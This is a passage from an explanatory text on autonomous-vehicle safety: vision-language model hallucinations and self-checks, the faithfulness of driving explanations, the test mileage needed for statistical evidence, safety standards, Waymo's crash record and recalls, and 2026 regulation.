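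If slowing down isn't enough, the vehicle can pull over or, as a last resort, stop in its lane. Pulling over is safer, but the car has to find a clear space, which it may not be able to do if its perception is failing. Stopping in the lane needs almost no perception, but it makes the vehicle an obstacle. NHTSA also reviewed cases of Cruise robotaxis immobilised in the road and found no crashes or injuries among them. It added that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stops and whether its hazard lights come on automatically.

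A motorway at night is a much worse place to stop. The Honda in San Antonio was stationary in the centre lane, probably with its tail lights on and its hazard lights flashing, when the Ford hit it without braking. After a failure, a vehicle that uses motorways therefore needs enough working sensors and computing power to leave the traffic lane. If its developer can't provide that backup, the operational design domain shouldn't include motorways.

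## Vision-language models in vehicles

Conventional perception software usually reports objects from a fixed list of types, such as cars, cyclists and traffic lights. That list is little help when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. A vision-language model takes in images and text and outputs text, so it can in principle describe a scene that no developer planned for. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) gives such rare situations as the main reason for adding these models to driving systems.

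Developers use vision-language models in vehicles in two ways. Some keep a specialised driving module and let the vision-language model make only high-level decisions, such as giving way to a pedestrian. Others have one model do everything from camera image to path. Vision-language-action models are vision-language models that also output driving actions. Many of them write out their reasoning before choosing a path, which developers hope will improve driving in unfamiliar scenes and give people an explanation to read.

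Most of the published evidence on vision-language models in vehicles comes from research rather than from cars in service. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026), two of whose authors work at Mercedes-Benz, describes the models as "increasingly being explored" for scene understanding, decision-making and complete control of the car. By 2024, some carmakers had experimented with language models that talk to passengers, where a false statement doesn't affect how the car drives. The driving studies below all used recorded images or simulators, so none measures how often a model makes mistakes on a public road.

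### Listing the road users in 1,000 photographs

A vision-language model can report objects that aren't there, miss real ones or get the number wrong. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) counted all three kinds of error. The study gave three models 1,000 daytime front-camera images of Boston from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and asked them to list the road users and traffic lights in each. The prompt named seven types of object, excluded anything on the pavement, and required one entry per object, as in "car, car, traffic light red".

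Earlier work had found mistakes in the labels supplied with nuScenes, so two people labelled half of the images each, following the same rules. They then checked each other's labels and agreed on all of them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent sets of labels would be, since people who see an existing label may just accept it.

The study's error ratio for an image is

(phantom objects + missed objects) ÷ (all different objects in either list)

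Suppose the image shows two cars, a pedestrian and a red light, and the model answers "car, truck, traffic light red". The model has invented a truck and missed a car and the pedestrian. That makes three errors among the five different objects in the two lists, so the ratio is 3/5, or 60%. If the "truck" was really the second car, the wrong label counts twice, once as an invented truck and once as a missed car.

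| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists without any error | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error ratio | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Phantom objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Missed objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

GPT-4o missed about 14 objects for every one it invented. GPT-4.5-preview missed 532 fewer objects but invented 98 more, so a developer choosing between them has to weigh missed objects against invented ones, as when setting a detection threshold.

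A low share of perfect lists can hide fairly good performance on single objects. If every image contained five objects and a model got each one right 78% of the time, independently of the others, only 29% of its lists would be perfect. The error ratio treats a missed pedestrian ten metres ahead the same as a missed car at the far end of the street. Neither measure tests whether the model locates objects correctly.

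All three models are old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the results say little about what a developer could install today.

### Newer models in clear and degraded images

Mammen and colleagues tested five more recent models, all with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer because larger ones are slower and more expensive to run. One of their tests used 1,117 nuScenes questions about which objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing. The team repeated it with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and patches of dirt on the lens. Glare reduced performance the most on average. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

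| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, glare | Calibration gap, clear | Calibration gap, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8 | 22.0 |

Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 42% on clear images to 30% in glare. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% in glare. In that case, a car that slowed down only when the model's confidence was low would hardly react to the glare.

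Mammen and colleagues also tried an uncertainty score that accounts for how much an answer depends on the relevant parts of the image. Its best AUROC on these questions was 67% on clear images and 60% in glare. If the scores were normally distributed and 10% of correct answers were falsely flagged, it would catch about 25% of the errors on clear images and 18% in glare.

These models answered single questions instead of listing everything in view, so their accuracy can't be compared with GPT-4.5-preview's 28.7% rate of perfect lists. They are also much smaller than the leading assistants.

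A vision-language model should abstain when the images don't contain the answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tested this by asking each question twice, once with enough evidence to answer it and once without. For example, a sequence of frames may show whether a cyclist is moving, while a single frame does not. To pass, a model had to answer correctly in the first case, abstain in the second, and mark the relevant objects in the image.

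The best model without special training answered 67% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence, but the pass rate on the full test was 22%. Training on similar pairs raised Gemma-4-12B's pass rate to 63%, nearly three times its earlier result. The training and test scenes didn't overlap, but the same procedure produced both sets of questions, so part of the improvement may come from learning which kinds of view this benchmark treats as insufficient.

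### Why distant pedestrians disappear

Theodoridis and colleagues looked inside small models to find where the information gets lost. They used a simulator to create images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian stands ahead, and trained simple probes on a model's activations to distinguish the versions. All the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, since computers in vehicles can't run large ones.

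The probes detected an object's presence almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres but less well at 30 to 50 metres. A pedestrian 30 metres away occupies only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 30 metres to react and stop, so the signal weakens at about the distance where the car must detect a pedestrian to stop in time. The probes read the number of objects from the activations less accurately than their presence, and a pedestrian's walking direction less accurately still. DriveFusionQA, a model trained on driving questions, showed much the same pattern as the general models.

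In some cases the probe found the right answer in the model's activations, but the model still gave the wrong one. For these failures, further training on how to use the information seems more promising than a sharper image or a better image encoder, which might help when the information is missing from the activations.

The signals the probes found influence what a model writes. When Theodoridis and colleagues shifted one model's activations in the "no person" direction, it stopped mentioning a man crossing the road but still described the cornfields and the barn.

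### A self-check that rejects nearly everything

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tested a check for use while driving, when no human labels are available. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers to the same question, and they adapted it to images. LLaVA described each of the 1,000 images five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each of the other four responses supported the first. The software accepted the first response if the average support was above 0.5.

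| LLaVA's response | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 633 |
| Wrong | 5 | 305 |

Of the 62 accepted responses, 57 were correct, a precision of 92%. But the check also rejected 633 of the 690 correct responses. Of the rejected responses, 67% were correct, compared with 69% of all responses, so a rejection barely indicates whether LLaVA was wrong. A car that slowed down after every rejection would do so for 94% of images. A second run gave nearly identical results.

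Even the 8% error rate among accepted responses is uncertain. With only 62 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 17.5%.

The check is also far too slow for emergency braking. A model took about six seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. The software needs five responses and then four comparisons, so it would take longer unless it ran them in parallel. Even if it completed a check every six seconds, the car would get an accepted description only about every 97 seconds on average.

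The meaning of "correct" is also unclear. The self-check experiment counts 690 of LLaVA's responses as correct, whereas the earlier comparison found only 7.8% of its lists free of errors, or 78 in 1,000. The two experiments must have used different criteria, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The original version of the method, described in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024), may explain it. That version tested whether the types of object in a description were present and ignored how many there were. If the new experiment did the same, "car" would pass as correct for a street with six cars, and the 92% would not show whether the accepted lists had the right numbers.

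A more basic weakness is that the check tests only whether the other responses support what the first one contains. If LLaVA's first response leaves out a cyclist, there is no claim about the cyclist to test, so the response can pass even if all four others mention one. LLaVA missed twice as many objects as it invented, so the check targets its less common error.

### Choosing the most typical caption

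Another approach is to collect several descriptions and keep the one that agrees best with the rest. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, do this without asking another model to judge:

1. Three small vision-language models describe the same image, and an embedding model turns every caption into a vector.
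2. The software stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix M. It then finds the few main directions that account for 95% of the variation and rebuilds every row from those directions alone, which gives a simpler matrix R.
3. The remainder, E = M − R, contains whatever the shared directions don't capture. The length of a caption's row in E is its score.
4. The software selects the caption with the lowest score.

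If most captions describe parked cars and one adds a bus, the bus should leave a larger remainder and raise that caption's score.

Long and colleagues tested the method on 300 nuScenes images, shrunk to about 400 by 300 pixels to provoke more errors. The selected caption was free of hallucinations in 87% of cases, compared with 71% to 80% for a single caption from one model. Choosing among ten captions from the same model gave only 73% to 81%, so most of the gain came from combining different models.

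They also compared it with a debate, in which each model rewrote its caption twice after reading the others. In the debates, 79% to 82% of captions had no hallucinations, and the process took about twice as long or more. With 300 images, chance could explain the five-point lead over the best debate result.

Like the self-check, the ranking method can miss omissions. Long and colleagues checked the sentences in the selected caption for false content but did not penalise it for leaving something out. If only one model detects a pedestrian, mentioning her makes its caption less typical, and the software may choose one that omits her. In the paper's example, the caption with the lowest score was one of the vaguest. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't remove a nonexistent object that all three models report.

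Mammen and colleagues instead tried to improve the answer itself with Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) to find and emphasise the regions that matter for the question. On clear images, this raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the nuScenes questions by 8.0 points but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 4.0 points. It also lowered Alpamayo's accuracy by 4.1 points on a test of distances and directions, possibly because emphasising part of an image adds no information about movement. On questions from French driving-theory tests, Alpamayo became more accurate but its confidence became less reliable.

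| Method | Tested on | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 1,000 images, LLaVA checked by GPT-4o | 6% of responses accepted, 92% of them correct | About 6 seconds per model response |
| Debate | 300 shrunken images, three small models | 79–82% of captions free of hallucinations | 1.7 to 2.6 seconds per image |
| Caption ranking | The same 300 images and models | 87% of selected captions free of hallucinations | 0.84 seconds per image |
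| Visual Evidence Augmentation | Three large question sets, five models, clear images | Accuracy changed by −4 to +8 points | From under 1 second to 3 seconds, on top of the answer |

The results can't be ranked because each study defined a correct output differently. The times are easier to interpret. Long and colleagues call their method practical for real-time driving, but a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 12 metres in 0.84 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for deciding how to pass roadworks, but emergency braking needs a faster system that doesn't wait for a caption.

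Research outside driving suggests that errors in text about images are still hard to find, at least when the images or questions are tricky. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams tried to mark the exact hallucinated words in answers about photographs. The photographs and questions came from collections of difficult cases, such as ambiguous scenes, questions with a false premise and a three-legged cat. Each system's score was the amount of text that both it and human annotators marked, divided by the amount that either marked. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and the best systems averaged 0.51 across four languages.

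### When the explanation doesn't match the driving

A vision-language-action model can write "slowing for the pedestrian" without slowing down. It can also write a sensible explanation for braking that is unrelated to why it braked. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined both problems at Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory by running ORION, Alpamayo R1 and the newer Alpamayo v1.5 in a driving simulator.

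ORION's explanations were often wrong about the scene. In tests with a pedestrian, 60% to 72% of them mentioned something that wasn't there, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. When a pedestrian stood in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, its explanations mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time. In a manual check of 126 explanations, 14% contradicted themselves.

Yet ORION's stated intention usually matched its driving. Agreement ranged from 74% to 100% across the tests, while for Alpamayo v1.5 it fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. Part of Alpamayo's mismatch was harmless, because the car was already moving very slowly when its stated intention was still to brake.

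Agreement alone doesn't show that the explanation influences the driving, since both may simply follow from the same image. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the explanation with other text and left everything else unchanged. On an empty road, they gave ORION one of its own explanations from a moment when it had braked, and then two meaningless versions:

| Text given to ORION | Moments at which it planned to travel less far | Average change in planned distance over 3 seconds |
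|---|---|---|
| The original explanation | 82% | −0.44 metres |
| The same words in random order | 81% | −0.43 metres |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90% | −0.85 metres |

The text affects ORION's path, but its meaning doesn't seem to matter. An investigator who read ORION's explanation after a crash would learn little about why the car acted as it did.

Alpamayo v1.5's driving changed with the meaning of the text. When the inserted explanation described a car ahead on the empty road, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds, and 15 metres less when it described a nonexistent pedestrian. The explanations of such a model reflect its driving more faithfully, but a hallucination in them can also make the vehicle brake. On another empty route, Alpamayo's explanations described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the vehicle got stuck in all four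 trials. It completed the route every time when the researchers replaced the model's text with an instruction to accelerate.

The simulator probably exaggerates these effects. Alpamayo's developers trained it on real roads, so it may have interpreted the simulator's artificial images less accurately and therefore relied more on the text. ORION did not have this problem, because its training data came from the same simulator.

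A developer can run the same replacement test before release. If shuffled words change the path as much as the original explanation does, the developer shouldn't present the explanations to passengers or investigators as reasons for the path. If the meaning controls the path, the developer should scrutinize every phantom object in the text as closely as one from the perception software. The test should also pair a real obstacle with an explanation describing a clear road.

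## Deciding whether a self-driving vehicle is ready for the road

A developer who has tested a vehicle's perception software and its monitors still has to decide whether the whole vehicle may drive without a person at the wheel. The most direct test would be to drive it on public roads until its death rate can be compared with that of human drivers, but this would take far longer than any developer has before release.

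### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far a self-driving vehicle must drive without a death before its developer can be 95% confident that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the distance is 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

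Like the tutor with half the permitted error rate, a vehicle with half the human death rate would usually fail such a test, because it would have only a 22% chance of causing no deaths. Permitting one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the vehicle is better than human drivers can take even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving, but criticizes such models for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little here, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 44 deaths over that distance, but it matters a lot for a fleet with only two or three deaths.

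Less severe crashes are more common, so a test based on them takes less time. At the human rate RAND used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the required distance without an injury falls to 3.9 million miles, or about nine weeks for the same hundred cars. In practice, the tester has to allow a fixed number of injuries, because other drivers will hit even a faultless car.

A low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate. A fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would still kill as many people if each of its injury crashes were five times as likely to be fatal.

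The miles were also driven by a particular version of the software. If the developer changes how the car predicts other road users, some of the evidence from those miles may no longer apply, and developers release new versions far more often than once every twelve years.

### What simulation can show

Simulation lets a developer create more dangerous encounters in a day than a road fleet experiences in years. The developer can rebuild a real drive from its sensor recordings and vary it, for example by having a pedestrian step out half a second earlier or a van hide her for longer.

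Waymo, a robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes that people make, but the test can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes, because records of human crashes don't include them.

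In pre-release tests, Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger, a harder standard to meet than the average human driver.

A developer has to validate the simulator before relying on it, for example by running the same 50 manoeuvres on a test track and in simulation. Suppose the software first reports a dummy pedestrian at 45 metres on the track and at 60 metres in the simulator. The simulated images are too easy to interpret, and at 50 km/h the simulated car has about one more second to react. The developer should also compare the detections made at the shortest distances separately, because these lead to crashes and can differ even when the averages match.

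A simulator that skips perception, as in the injection study, can test planning but can't show whether a camera would have detected anything.

### From the test track to the street

Closed-course tests use the real sensors, brakes and tyres, and the developer can repeat them exactly. But they are slow and cover only hazards that someone thought of. For example, the standard tests that the Ford in Philadelphia had passed did not include approaching a stationary vehicle at the speed the Ford was travelling.

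A developer can expose the software to unplanned situations without added danger by running it in a car that a person is driving. In this setup, often called shadow mode, the software receives live sensor data and plans a path but doesn't control the vehicle. A thousand cars each driving 30 miles a day would record the software's decisions over 30,000 miles daily. Engineers can then review the moments when the software would have braked and the driver didn't, or the reverse.

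Some of those disagreements will result from the driver's mistakes, so the driver's action can't serve as ground truth. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the software had been in control. If the software wanted to merge and the driver waited, nobody knows whether the car behind would have made room.

In supervised driving, the software drives while a safety driver stands ready to take over. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety because a cautious driver intervenes more often than a relaxed one. A better measure is the number of takeovers that prevented a crash, which developers can estimate by simulating what would have happened without each one.

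Supervision can also fail. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

The last kind of evidence comes from a small driverless release, in which the developer starts with a few cars on familiar roads and then widens the operational design domain. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo enters new cities in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

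Each expansion exposes the public to whatever risk remains, so larger expansions can do more harm. A fleet that has driven 1 million miles without a serious crash could still have a true rate of three per million. At that rate, expanding to 10 million miles would lead to about 30 serious crashes. Doubling the distance at each step, and stopping at the first sign of trouble, limits the harm. Developers also need separate evidence for each new type of road, however many miles the fleet has driven elsewhere.

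### Safety cases and the standards behind them

A safety case combines these results into a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk on certain streets at up to 50 km/h. The developer splits this into claims about particular hazards, then gives evidence and assumptions for each one. A reviewer can then see which claims rest on track tests, which on simulations, and which on somebody's judgement.

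Four standards cover different parts of the work. The last column applies each to a pedestrian whom the car overlooks at night.

| Standard | Subject | What the developer has to do | The overlooked pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Rate each hazard by severity, exposure and how well people can control it, then apply stricter engineering to the worst | The camera loses power |
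| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, including foreseeable misuse | Find the conditions that trigger them, improve or restrict the system, and search for unknown ones | The camera works, but dark clothing gives too little contrast |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Set safety requirements for the model and its data, and show that training and testing meet them | The training images contain too few people in dark clothing |
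| UL 4600 | The safety case as a whole | Address a long list of topics, support each claim with evidence, and have someone independent assess the result | The evidence covers only people standing upright |

Most of the perception errors described earlier fall under ISO 21448, because nothing in the vehicle has broken. None of the four standards sets a maximum number of crashes per mile, so the developer has to choose a limit and justify it.

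The people who write a safety case usually want the vehicle released, so an independent assessor should look for evidence against each claim as well as check the evidence supplied.

### One hazard, from analysis to release

Suppose a developer plans to run robotaxis on city streets at up to 50 km/h, day and night. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

The hazard is that the car reaches a pedestrian in its lane without braking. The likely triggers are an unlit street, dark clothing and glare from oncoming headlights. At 50 km/h on a wet road, with a half-second delay before braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 31 metres to stop. The developer therefore requires the software to report the pedestrian at 35 metres or more and keep reporting her until the car has stopped.

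An earlier calculation allowed one missed pedestrian in 45 million encounters. The developer assigns a tenth of that allowance, or one miss in 450 million encounters, to people in dark clothing who are in the car's lane on an unlit street. If one encounter in 10,000 involves such a person, the limit is one miss in 45,000 of those encounters.

Showing directly that the vehicle meets the limit on missed pedestrians would take 135,000 track runs without a miss. At ten minutes each, they would occupy one track day and night for more than two and a half years. The developer instead does 700 runs and records whether the camera and the lidar each detect the dummy. If neither ever misses it, each sensor's miss rate is probably below 1 in 233. If the two also miss independently of each other, both will miss the same person less than once in 54,000 times, which is within the limit.

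Without assuming independence, the 700 runs show only that joint misses occur less than once in 233 times. More than 99% of the claimed reduction in risk from that rate to the limit therefore depends on the assumption. It may not hold, because some dark clothing reflects little visible or laser light. The developer has to look for joint misses by varying fabric, posture and rain in a validated simulator and by reviewing night recordings from supervised cars.

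**Release criterion.** Before testing, the developer records that the car may use unlit streets at 50 km/h only if every detection in the 700 runs occurs at least 35 metres away and the search finds no joint miss. If the car fails, the developer may test it in a new set of runs at 30 km/h, a speed from which it can stop within 13 metres on a wet road. If it passes, it may use unlit streets at up to that speed. Otherwise, unlit streets stay outside the operational design domain. After release, the developer tracks the number of late detections per encounter and withdraws permission if it exceeds a limit set in advance.

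### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts and intervals below follow from Waymo's published figures, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

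| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same counties, with more weight given to the areas where Waymo drives most. This group has 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo had 0.67. Using RAND's national figure of 0.77 injuries per million miles instead would make Waymo look only slightly better than human drivers, but that figure counts injured people rather than crashes, omits unreported crashes and includes motorways and country roads.

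That local rate is corrected for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without the correction, the human rate falls to about 2.6 and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%, so most of the reduction remains. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this correction.

Drunk drivers and old cars also raise the human crash rate. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo reduced the effect of old cars by comparing claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, though the comparison still included impaired drivers. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

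The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's vehicles were in 88 that caused injuries, nearly half of all their injury crashes, compared with 169 expected from human drivers. The published totals don't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit from behind, so readers can't tell how many involved needless braking.

Waymo staff carried out the main analysis, but the company publishes the data needed to repeat it, and journals have reviewed the method. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo matches its cars with human drivers by area rather than route and can't adjust for time of day, so Quartz overstates the similarity when it describes a comparison with people driving identical routes at the same time.

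The total distance is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, yet Waymo says it still can't draw a conclusion about deaths alone. RAND's distance is enough only if nobody dies, and Waymo drove its miles with many versions of its software.

Early crash rates are unstable because they are based on few crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles. That was about three crashes, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles, so the later rate of 0.67 isn't evidence that the cars have become worse.

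Raw totals can mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes reported for automated vehicles in California in 2026. This doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous, because the totals don't account for how far each company drove. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

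Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. Its good record on city streets therefore couldn't show whether its cars were ready for freeways, where they had problems in 2026.

### Errors found after release

A Waymo software update in August 2025 introduced an error that made some cars drive on too early after stopping or slowing for a school bus, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software then sometimes wrongly concluded that the car was in the bus's way.

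Waymo's software detected the school bus and made its error several seconds later, so it would have passed a test of whether the car detects a school bus and stops. Waymo released the software widely in mid-September, recorded the first known case on 22 September and finished updating its 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence by itself, since a car gets one only if someone reports or records the violation.

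Waymo's cars have also made errors in freeway construction zones. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The cases probably came in clusters because cars running the same software make the same errors, as copies of an AI tutor do.

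Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software and began to return on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo expanded its California service in August. Then three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company suspended freeway driving elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures.

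Confirming such a fix on public roads takes too long. A fleet that passes 1,000 freeway closures a month would need 30 months without an error to show that it enters fewer than one closure in 10,000. The developer therefore has to test the fix in simulation and on a track first, using closures the engineers hadn't seen when they wrote it.

Two further recalls involve errors that a test of object detection alone could miss. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. In the other case, a car following a police officer's directions at a junction was in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

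### The rules in December 2026

No UN regulation on driverless vehicles is in force yet. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules on 24 June 2026. The first, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation can enter into force at the end of January 2027.

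The second is a global technical regulation, which takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists its main requirements: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. The regulation sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so the outcome depends heavily on how well regulators examine the manufacturer's safety case. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating the rules as definitive proof that the technology works.

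In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before release. It acts mainly after release, through investigations and recalls, and requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin.

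States decide whether and where driverless cars may operate. California issues separate permits for testing and for public service, and it can restrict them, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. To return to freeways there, Waymo has to show the DMV that it has corrected the problems. According to Engadget, the company may meanwhile test on freeways in other states with safety drivers. That would take it back to an earlier stage of the release process.

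The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only indirectly to AI covered by vehicle type-approval law. The European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. A carmaker therefore deals with the authority that approves its vehicles and doesn't need a separate assessment under the Act.

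The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, include an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the rate for human drivers in the US. Showing that a vehicle meets this limit from driving data alone would take about 900 million miles without a death.
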